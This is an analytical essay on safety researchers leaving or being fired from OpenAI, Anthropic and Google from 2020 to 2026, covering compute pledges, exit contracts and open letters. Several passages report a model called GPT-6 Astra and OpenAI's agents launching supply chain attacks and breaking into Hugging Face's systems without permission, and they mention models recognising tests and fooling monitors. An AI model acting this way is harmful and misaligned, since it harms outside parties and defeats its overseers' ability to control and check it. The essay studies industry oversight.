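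OpenAI probably didn't learn of the problem from AISI's report, because Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* had described such behaviour soon after the launch. OpenAI kept the model on sale after that finding was public, so the harm can't be explained simply as a flaw that staff missed. The company may have had a reasonable defence. When it studied the July attack, it found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could make attempts to compromise its infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer. If they restrain GPT-6 Astra as well, customers face much less danger than AISI's simulations suggest. But OpenAI would then be relying on those protections, because the model still attacks without permission when they are missing, and OpenAI had run its own tests without them in July.

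## Departures from 2020 to 2025

Safety staff who can't change what their company does can still quit, and outsiders often learn about a dispute only when someone quits. But people usually leave a job for several reasons, and they choose which ones to make public.

How much a resignation shows depends first on what the person could see. A head of alignment who asks for computing power knows whether the company supplied it, while a policy researcher may know only what colleagues have said. It also matters whether the person objects to a specific decision, which others can check, or has lost trust in general. Someone who gives up most of their savings when resigning is probably sincere, but may still be wrong. Someone who moves to a rival may have left partly because they wanted the new job. It also helps to note which claims the company doesn't deny in its response. If the company changed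 something afterwards, it may have had other reasons to do so.

Public complaints are also a biased sample, because people who are content to stay rarely publish their reasons. If 80 of a company's 100 safety staff are satisfied and 20 are not, the public may hear from five of the 20 and none of the 80. Contracts that forbid criticism, which OpenAI used until May 2024, bias the sample in the opposite direction by suppressing complaints.

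### The people who founded Anthropic

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021. Only some of them were safety staff. His sister Daniela had been vice president of safety and policy, but others had mainly worked on building or releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3. The group's leaders were, however, senior enough to see how OpenAI made decisions.

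The usual explanation for why Dario Amodei's group left OpenAI is that they thought it was careless. The Information reported that Amodei and others worried about how quickly OpenAI was commercialising its work. Amodei rejects part of this. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the group had not left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said that arguing with somebody else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

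The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* reports that Keach Hagey found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation, but also less noble motives: personal slights and power struggles, particularly between Amodei and Greg Brockman, and a constant feeling of being overlooked. To Vima also mentions disputes over power and credit. In Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, the Amodeis describe Sam Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse", according to Fortune (2025).

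These accounts are compatible, because someone who thinks the chief executive manipulates colleagues has reason both to doubt his promises about safety and to want a different boss. But the accounts are more about a worsening relationship than about any single dangerous decision, so outsiders can't easily check how much safety mattered.

OpenAI announced the departure of Anthropic's founders in friendly terms and said their new project would probably focus less on products and more on research, which it did for two years. The founders gave up senior jobs, but their shares in Anthropic have since made leaving very profitable.

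The departure of Anthropic's founders changed more than any other. Anthropic published the first safety framework and held back the first Claude, but it also became the competitor whose releases OpenAI now has to respond to. If the founders had stayed, OpenAI would have had one fewer rival. It might also have been more careful, though Altman might have won every argument anyway. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it approached Amodei about replacing him and merging the two companies, according to The Information. Neither happened, but the directors evidently still wanted the people who had left.

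### Superalignment and the 20 percent pledge

OpenAI launched its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a huge scale. To get there, it would use AI to help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone. It would also search models for bad behaviour, examine their internal computations, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

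This research needs a lot of computing power, and OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". That meant a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, though many people took it to mean a fifth of the company's computers. Zack Stein-Perlman, quoted in *OpenAI: Exodus* (Mowshowitz, 2024), pointed out that this might be quite little by 2027. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by the date of the pledge, then used 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. The pledge would come to 20 units out of 1,500, or 1.3 percent. OpenAI had also dedicated the computing power to the problem, not specifically to the new team, and expected other teams to contribute.

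Even so, the team never got close to the amount of computing power it was promised, according to six people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Executives also routinely refused its requests for extra chips between the quarterly budget meetings. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. One source said that nobody told the team how the 20 percent would be calculated. It could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

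If OpenAI intended to provide most of the computing power in the last year, it had not yet broken its promise by the spring of 2024, but that wouldn't excuse refusals that were already delaying research. The team published a well-known experiment in December 2023, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

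One of the sources said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Five others said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. According to the sources, he had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments about its budget.

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was "both safe and beneficial". OpenAI defines AGI roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work. Fortune (2024) took his statement as a sign that he was not leaving over safety. But under OpenAI's exit papers at the time, former employees who criticised the company could lose their shares. Sutskever testified two years later that his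 stake was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). A better clue to his views is that in June 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that promised to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure.

Leike at first wrote only "I resigned." On 17 May he explained that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. He wanted it to put much more effort into security, monitoring, alignment and other preparations for the next generations of models. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

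Leike's account of the team's computing power is strong evidence because he ran the team and knew what it had asked for, and other people confirmed what he said. He gave up an executive post, but he joined Anthropic within two weeks to do similar work, so he may not have lost much by leaving. He did not name any dangerous model that OpenAI had released over his objections. His complaint was mostly about preparing for models that did not yet exist, so it is harder to test.

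Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The next day he and Brockman published a longer statement. Mowshowitz, who reprints it, thinks it contained nothing new. Altman and Brockman wrote that nobody had a proven method for reaching AGI safely, that OpenAI's safety work had to keep up with each new model, and that it was acceptable if this delayed releases. They did not mention the 20 percent or deny that the team had been short of resources. Kahn read the statement as a shift towards testing the models OpenAI was developing and away from theoretical work on much stronger ones.

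OpenAI dissolved the team, which had about 25 members left, and said that other research groups would absorb its work, Quartz reported. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over Leike's role but left for Anthropic in August. OpenAI also created the Safety and Security Committee before the end of May, with Altman in charge at first, according to Fortune (2024). The committee can now halt a release without him. The timing suggests that the resignations contributed to the committee's creation, although OpenAI had other critics to satisfy.

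Some observers thought OpenAI had lost little. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that people who share a fear of some great evil push one another to extremes until their employer marginalises them, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's leaders could not easily have used that argument to justify cutting the team's budget, because Altman had signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was more sympathetic to moving the researchers into the main research group. They might influence a model earlier if they worked beside the people training it, but they would lose a leader whose job was to fight for their share of computing power.

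### Four disputed dismissals

Google removed both leaders of its Ethical AI team within three months. The team's members were safety staff in the sense used here because they studied harms such as bias, though they worried more about what existing systems were doing to people than about superintelligence.

In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, was working with colleagues on a paper about the dangers of large language models, including bias, energy use, and text so fluent that readers trust it too much. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, and criticised an email in which she had told colleagues to stop working on diversity programmes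 she considered useless. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, said the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks and had ignored research on efficiency and on reducing bias.

Mitchell protested publicly and used a program to search her email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February. It said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems.

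Even if Google was right about the deadline, it may have had a bad reason for blocking a paper that criticised a technology it wanted to sell. Thousands of its employees and outside academics protested. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the way Gebru's departure had made some employees doubt their place at Google, and the company promised to change its procedures for research reviews and sensitive departures. The paper appeared in March 2021, and the dispute brought it far more readers.

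OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner, who worked on Superalignment, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June that he had removed what he considered sensitive from a document about preparing for AGI and sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He had also given board members a memo warning that OpenAI was badly protected against foreign spies, and he said the company told him this was part of the reason it fired him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Mowshowitz thought the leak sounded technical and harmless, but said there might have been more to it. Izmailov published no comparable account.

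Gebru, Mitchell and Aschenbrenner had all embarrassed their employers shortly before being removed for other stated reasons. The timing is suspicious, but they may still have broken company rules. Outsiders could judge better if they knew whether other employees had done the same things and kept their jobs, but neither Google nor OpenAI has published enough to show this.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and the exit papers

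Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. He said he quit after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". This is a general loss of trust, and he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that he had no access to what happened behind the scenes after the board crisis. But he was willing to make an unusually large sacrifice for the right to say he had lost confidence.

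OpenAI's exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and believed he was giving up shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement on 17 May, the day Leike explained his resignation. The agreement banned former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that it existed would break it. Employees' first contracts said that if they left, they had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested shares, which they had already earned. Someone who read this carefully would probably have expected a promise not to sue, but the release they were asked to sign years later also contained the ban on criticism.

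Vox then obtained hundreds of pages of documents. In two cases OpenAI had given departing employees seven days to sign, and it resisted when people asked for more time to consult a lawyer. When one of them still refused, the company said he could not take part in the sales it organised for employees' shares. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so he might never have been able to sell the shares he kept.

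Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he was embarrassed because he had not known about the threat to do so. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Altman had signed incorporation documents in April 2023 that gave the company broad powers to cancel former employees' shares. His signature means that he approved the powers behind the threat, but it doesn't prove that he lied, because executives often sign documents they haven't read closely.

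On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It removed the ban on criticising the company from its standard exit papers and released former employees who had accepted it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo therefore kept his shares, but his refusal to sign is no less credible, because he had expected to lose them.

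The old terms make it hard to interpret former employees' silence before that date. Some presumably kept quiet to protect their money. Others had not understood what they were signing. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* includes statements from former staff about whether they signed and were later released. One recalls thinking it absurd that the clause could forbid reasonable criticism. This person had sold all their OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work.

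In July 2024 Sam McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had used such agreements in some severance deals. He said the company was removing them from its standard contracts and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic had not threatened anyone's vested shares.

People who were free to criticise a company were still not free to disclose its secrets. When current and former employees published their "right to warn" letter in June, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* faulted them for giving few details. Their confidentiality agreements may explain why, but readers still had to take much of the criticism on trust.

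### Miles Brundage and Steven Adler

Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for AGI, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years. He wanted to publish more freely and to advise governments and the public more independently. He also thought he had done much of what he set out to do there. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. If they disagreed, it was about whether the company was on course to be ready in time.

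OpenAI dissolved Brundage's AGI Readiness team and offered its members other jobs. One of them, Rosie Campbell, saw no job there that would let her concentrate on the same work, so she left too. She later testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products, and that it would be difficult to achieve its mission "without that kind of work being done", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Elon Musk's lawyers chose her as a witness in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI because her evidence helped their case, but her account of the team's end matches what Brundage said at the time.

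Adler left in November 2024 after four years of safety work that included testing for dangerous abilities. Explaining his departure the following January, he said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. He thought no company knew how to align AGI, and that even a company that wanted to be responsible would face rivals who cut corners to catch up.

OpenAI could have addressed part of Brundage's complaint by relaxing its publication rules, and Leike's by giving his team more chips. It could not have resolved Adler's complaint on its own, because he objected to a race between companies. At least one of the three complaints was therefore not about OpenAI's safety budget.

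### What the departures achieved and cost

The clearest benefit to employees was the change in their contracts. The terms had existed since 2019, and OpenAI abandoned them within a week of the first report. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, the leaked documents and anger among current staff all contributed. Another researcher working quietly inside the company probably would not have achieved this, because few employees knew the exact terms until they left.

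The public also learned how little the 20 percent pledge had meant in practice. Thane Ruthenis, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, welcomed the resignations, arguing that the alignment staff were already powerless to change OpenAI's direction and that their departure only made this visible. If he was right, the company lost a good reputation it hadn't earned, but very little protection.

Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had probably made a positive difference at OpenAI, though he wished he had left earlier. He also said that some former Superalignment researchers were doing similar work on other teams. He estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained in August 2024. OpenAI did not dispute his figures in its response, which said it was proud of its safety record and its scientific approach to risk.

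Much of the expertise that OpenAI lost went to Anthropic with Leike and Schulman, so AI safety research as a whole lost less than OpenAI did. Internal opposition transfers less easily, because a researcher at Anthropic can publish a better training method but can't object in a meeting at OpenAI. If the most worried half of a team leaves, the remaining half will be less worried on average even if nobody has changed their mind, and the next person with doubts will have fewer allies.

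OpenAI's later failures are hard to blame on these departures because of when they happened. OpenAI squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into about a week while Leike was still head of alignment, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra more than two years after he left.

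## Departures and dismissals in 2026

Until 2026, most safety staff who quit a frontier AI company in public protest left OpenAI. Anthropic had largely avoided such criticism, as Nolan noted, and had hired Jan Leike, the best known of OpenAI's critics. Between February and September 2026, three researchers left Anthropic and issued public warnings. By early October, OpenAI had lost four more safety staff, three of whom it had fired.

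### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team since it began. He worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on models' tendency to flatter users. In January he published a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found thousands of exchanges a day that distorted people's perception of reality, according to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026).

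Sharma resigned on 9 February. In a letter posted on X, he warned that "the world is in peril" from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one (quoted in Intelligibberish, *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves*, 2026). He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. News reports often quoted that line as an accusation against the company, although Sharma wrote that he had seen the same thing in himself and in society at large, and he named no decision that Anthropic had got wrong.

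Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work, and noted that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of all its safeguards. The statement corrected some headlines but didn't address his comments about pressure.

A day after Sharma resigned, Zoë Hitzig wrote in *The New York Times* that she had left OpenAI after two years as a researcher because of its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Future Humanism admits that Sharma's letter invites scepticism, partly because it refers to an obscure spiritual philosophy, but argues that the week's other events make his warning more credible. They add little credibility, because a dispute about advertising at OpenAI doesn't show whether Anthropic's leaders ignored their safeguards researchers. Tech Brew (2026) also counted two departures from Elon Musk's xAI as part of the same ethical problem, although both men had posted friendly farewells.

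Later that month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safety procedures fell behind. Sharma led a team, so he may well have known this was coming, and if he did, his remark about values would have referred to it. He has never said so, and without a specific claim his letter is weak evidence about how Anthropic behaves.

### Joe Benton and Jacob Coxon

Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR. He had meant to explain his reasons at some point, and did so on 11 September because Coxon's resignation that week made him want to say more.

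Benton argues that society should consider controlling how fast AI improves, and that merely holding progress at today's pace could be a win. He thinks engineers could build the technical tools for this, but that political will and legal protection are missing. Companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could face antitrust claims. He doubts that the political will can develop while "the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies", and points out that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. He does not accuse Anthropic of denying its safety team resources or overruling it.

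He therefore wants companies to disclose how quickly their models are improving and how close they are to AI that improves itself. He also wants stricter reporting of accidents and near misses, minimum standards for safety frameworks, and independent checks that companies meet them. An Anthropic employee can support all of this but can't independently check Anthropic, which is the work he expects to do at METR.

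He thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. This is direct evidence about the company, since he had worked on its safety team, and the January break-in that Anthropic overlooked for months supports him. His departure probably didn't cause Anthropic to give METR access in October, because METR had already been studying the company for more than two weeks when he left.

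Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician by training, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which the network learns from vast amounts of data. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his resignation post. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and called the race to superintelligence "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He added that many executives and senior researchers speak moderately to the press and express their fear in private.

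Coxon worked on capabilities, so his exit is weak evidence of how either company treats its safety staff. But he was well placed to know what the people who build the models believe. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. If he is right, a safety researcher at OpenAI may still be able to change how colleagues think, but most people at Anthropic already agree about the danger, so another persuasive researcher there might do little to change what the company does.

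Coxon was hopeful about cooperation. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American companies to agree to slow down, but that preventing a global race might require a measure as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models. He urged researchers to call for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on because "it's happening anyway".

Coxon's resignation reached far more people than Benton's, partly because two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what he said. Lawmakers also noticed, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). By early October, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down and Altman had backed him. Coxon may have added to the pressure for a slowdown, but more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had already asked for much the same in July.

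### David Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI on 3 October in an essay for *The Atlantic*. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*.

Robinson's essay mainly argues against what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He accepts that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but writes that the method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are getting bigger as the systems become more capable (both passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)).

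Invented figures can illustrate why he thinks a method that worked for years could stop working. Suppose each launch has a 10 percent chance of a serious failure that nobody foresaw. Over 12 launches, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 percent. A company can tolerate that if the failures are small and it learns from each one. Now suppose these lessons halve the chance of failure with each new generation of models, but a failure does three times as much damage because the models can do more. The expected damage then grows by a factor of ½ × 3 = 1.5 with each generation, even though the company is getting better at preventing failures. Trial and error makes a company safer only if its fixes reduce the chance of failure faster than new abilities increase the damage.

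Robinson blames the recent incidents on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate" at OpenAI. He calls his former colleagues smart and hard-working in a passage quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026), but says that a company rushing from one launch to the next can't take enough care. He also doesn't think OpenAI can rely on its models to behave well or on its tests to detect when they don't. He argues that the industry has not even defined alignment properly and that models are getting better at recognizing tests.

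He wants AI companies to copy the slow planning and layered safeguards of the nuclear and aviation industries, so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. OpenAI had little of this in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. If three safeguards each miss 10 percent of dangerous events independently, all three miss only 0.1 percent. Extra layers help much less if they share a weakness. For example, three monitors that all accept a model's claim that nothing is real will probably fail together.

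Robinson thinks the problem is OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He was still calling that culture "broken" a week later in an NPR interview with Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). His view is striking because he led the drafting of OpenAI's main safety rules and had good reason to think that rules matter.

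An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. These changes are sensible, but they fit Robinson's description because OpenAI was making them after its agents had broken into other people's systems. The company also said it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, which would fully answer Robinson if true. But OpenAI gave no measure of what it can safely manage, and it had failed to manage its agents safely in July.

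OpenAI could have made a stronger reply. Five days before the essay appeared, it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use it, and three days before that it had paused some of its training. A company that only rushed from launch to launch would have done neither. Some faults also appear only when large numbers of people use a model, and slow planning would not necessarily have revealed how much GPT-4o flattered its users. Trial and error is a reasonable way to find a fault like that, which OpenAI could reverse in a day or so, but a terrible way to find out that a model can escape. Robinson's argument is therefore much more convincing about the most capable models, including those that OpenAI uses only internally, than about how a chatbot talks to its users.

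Some people online were more interested in his finances than in the argument. One commenter wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they had owned and sold. That would help readers judge how much a person had sacrificed, but not whether trial and error guarantees failures. A person who no longer needs the salary may also find it easier to be frank.

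OpenAI had also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks before Robinson left. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the same argument for this that people gave for moving the Superalignment researchers in 2024, and adds that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten. But if Robinson is right about the hurry, the specialists in biology and hacking now work among the people with the tightest deadlines.

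### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up, and the July open letter had used it.

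OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not said publicly what the information was or who received it.

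*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) attributes the more specific allegation, that the dismissed researchers gave confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, to the *Journal*'s unnamed sources. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack in its comments to Forlini (2026) for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

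The researchers gave their own accounts on 8 October:

| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Investigating the attack, and preserving the company's ability to monitor its models | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property |
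| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and she later asked the IT department to remove it |

Korbak said that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni believes that the stated reasons were a pretext and that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before the company's short-term interests.

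According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three also published a four-page letter. They addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to two other groups at OpenAI, the Mission Advisory Council and the Safety Advisory Group. They denied being the source of an article in *The Information* on 1 September about whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra model properly. They feared the company would use their dismissal to end METR's work there or restrict its access, and they said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and still intended to bring in outside evaluators. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

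These accounts can be reconciled fairly easily. Wang says that OpenAI accused her of something unrelated to an outside group, so the unnamed sources' version does not seem to fit her case, though it does fit what Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them. OpenAI could have found real breaches of its rules and also looked harder for them because these employees were inconvenient. It could also have been getting stricter with everyone, as a company preparing to sell shares might.

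Korbak's case depends mainly on what he told METR. Someone whose job is to answer investigators' questions has to share information that is normally secret, and it may never have been clear how much was too much. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but he said it mattered a great deal what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to publish personnel records, but those reasons would not stop it from telling the three, in a private letter, exactly what they had done. Balesni publicly invited it to do so.

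Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI tolerated similar conduct by other employees, as was the case when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, also for an alleged leak. The Safety and Security Committee could find out, since the letter was addressed to it and its chair does not work for the company. Until somebody does, the dismissals are evidence that working closely with outside evaluators can be risky for OpenAI employees, but not that OpenAI punishes dissent.

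### Complaints about the race

In 2024 most complaints concerned problems that OpenAI's leaders could have fixed on their own, largely by giving safety researchers more computing power and influence. Leike's team wanted the computing power the company had promised but got only about 1 or 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to a *New Yorker* investigation summarised by Tech Brew. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was increasingly marginalising the people who thought about AGI safety.

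Benton and Coxon complained about a race that Anthropic could not stop alone. Steven Adler had already called the race a "very risky gamble" in January 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). By 2026, the idea had moved from one former employee's explanation to the centre of the argument.

The change may partly reflect which company people were leaving. In 2024 the critics came from OpenAI, where safety staff had a broken promise to complain about. Benton and Coxon came from Anthropic, which may have treated its safety staff better. The 2026 cases at OpenAI also concern OpenAI's own conduct. Robinson criticises a culture that its leaders could change, although slowing down would lose the company customers, and the three researchers dispute how the company treated them.

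Executives also find it much easier to agree with a complaint about the race than with one about their own decisions. Amodei can say that everyone should slow down without admitting that Anthropic has done anything wrong, and Altman can support him without giving any team more computing power. Companies can therefore use the race, though it is real, to excuse failures that have little to do with it. For example, OpenAI left its monitoring programs out of the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and competition did not force it to do so.

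Even so, if Benton is right, a company could give its safety staff all the computers and authority they asked for and still build dangerous models too quickly for fear of losing the race. Leike could escape OpenAI's priorities by moving to Anthropic, but a researcher who moves between frontier companies to escape the race only strengthens a different competitor. Joining an organisation that inspects the competitors made more sense for someone with Benton's complaint.

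## Checking whether staff can speak out

Benton and Coxon explained themselves in public only after they had resigned. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman called an unhappy employee's two options exit (leaving) and voice (staying and complaining). Hirschman argued that managers listen more carefully to a complaint if they believe the person might leave. But easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and managers then stop hearing their complaints.

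Safety researchers at frontier AI companies seem well placed both to speak out and to threaten to leave. Rivals want to hire them, so a threat to leave is believable. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive by threatening to quit. A single safety researcher has much less power, and an executive who finds that researcher a nuisance may be glad to see them go. A researcher who thinks every frontier company is reckless also can't convincingly threaten to join another one.

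Shares further weaken a researcher's threat to resign. Employees usually earn them over several years and lose any they have not yet earned when they leave. If a researcher would give up $3 million by resigning, the company's executives probably know it. Once a company is listed on a stock market, employees can sell their earned shares more easily, which makes it easier to leave. But an employee's alarming remark can then lower the share price the same day.

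*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) proposes that researchers pledge to stop capabilities work for some months, but only if enough of their peers at all the frontier companies make the same pledge. That way, nobody would have to sacrifice a job for a lone protest that didn't slow the race. The plan is based on a recent moratorium in biology, where researchers gave up a line of work on "mirror life" that they had pioneered. Safety staff couldn't simply copy the plan among themselves, because if only the testers stopped work, the company would go on training models with nobody checking them.

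### The letters of 2024 and 2026

Thirteen people, eleven of them current or former OpenAI staff, published a letter on 4 June 2024 about their right to criticise their employers. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- They would not use contracts to ban criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with money they had already earned.
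- They would give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let employees raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided the employees protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

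The fourth is the most demanding for a company. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the signatories, distinguishes trade secrets from other confidential information. A trade secret is information that would help another organisation copy the system. Confidential information is anything the company has not made public, including internal discussions and safety measures that give it no competitive advantage. A record of testers arguing that they needed more time would be confidential, but a rival could not use it to build a model. The distinction also matters to the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026. Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property, which leaves open whether he shared other confidential information.

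Five of the thirteen signatories still worked at a frontier company. The four at OpenAI signed anonymously, and the fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name.

Two years later, employees could sign a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, alongside their bosses. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and soon had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison. The signatories wanted the US government to back an international project to make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

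Support for the letter varied a lot between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from the first evening of signatures divided by the number of employees on LinkedIn. By that count, about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. Elon Musk's AI company was notably absent.

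Nearly a quarter of the letter's first 1,134 signatories (267) were anonymous in the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which should have made it safe to sign. Some may have wanted to keep their names off the internet, and others may have doubted that a view their chief executive approved of in July would still be welcome a year later.

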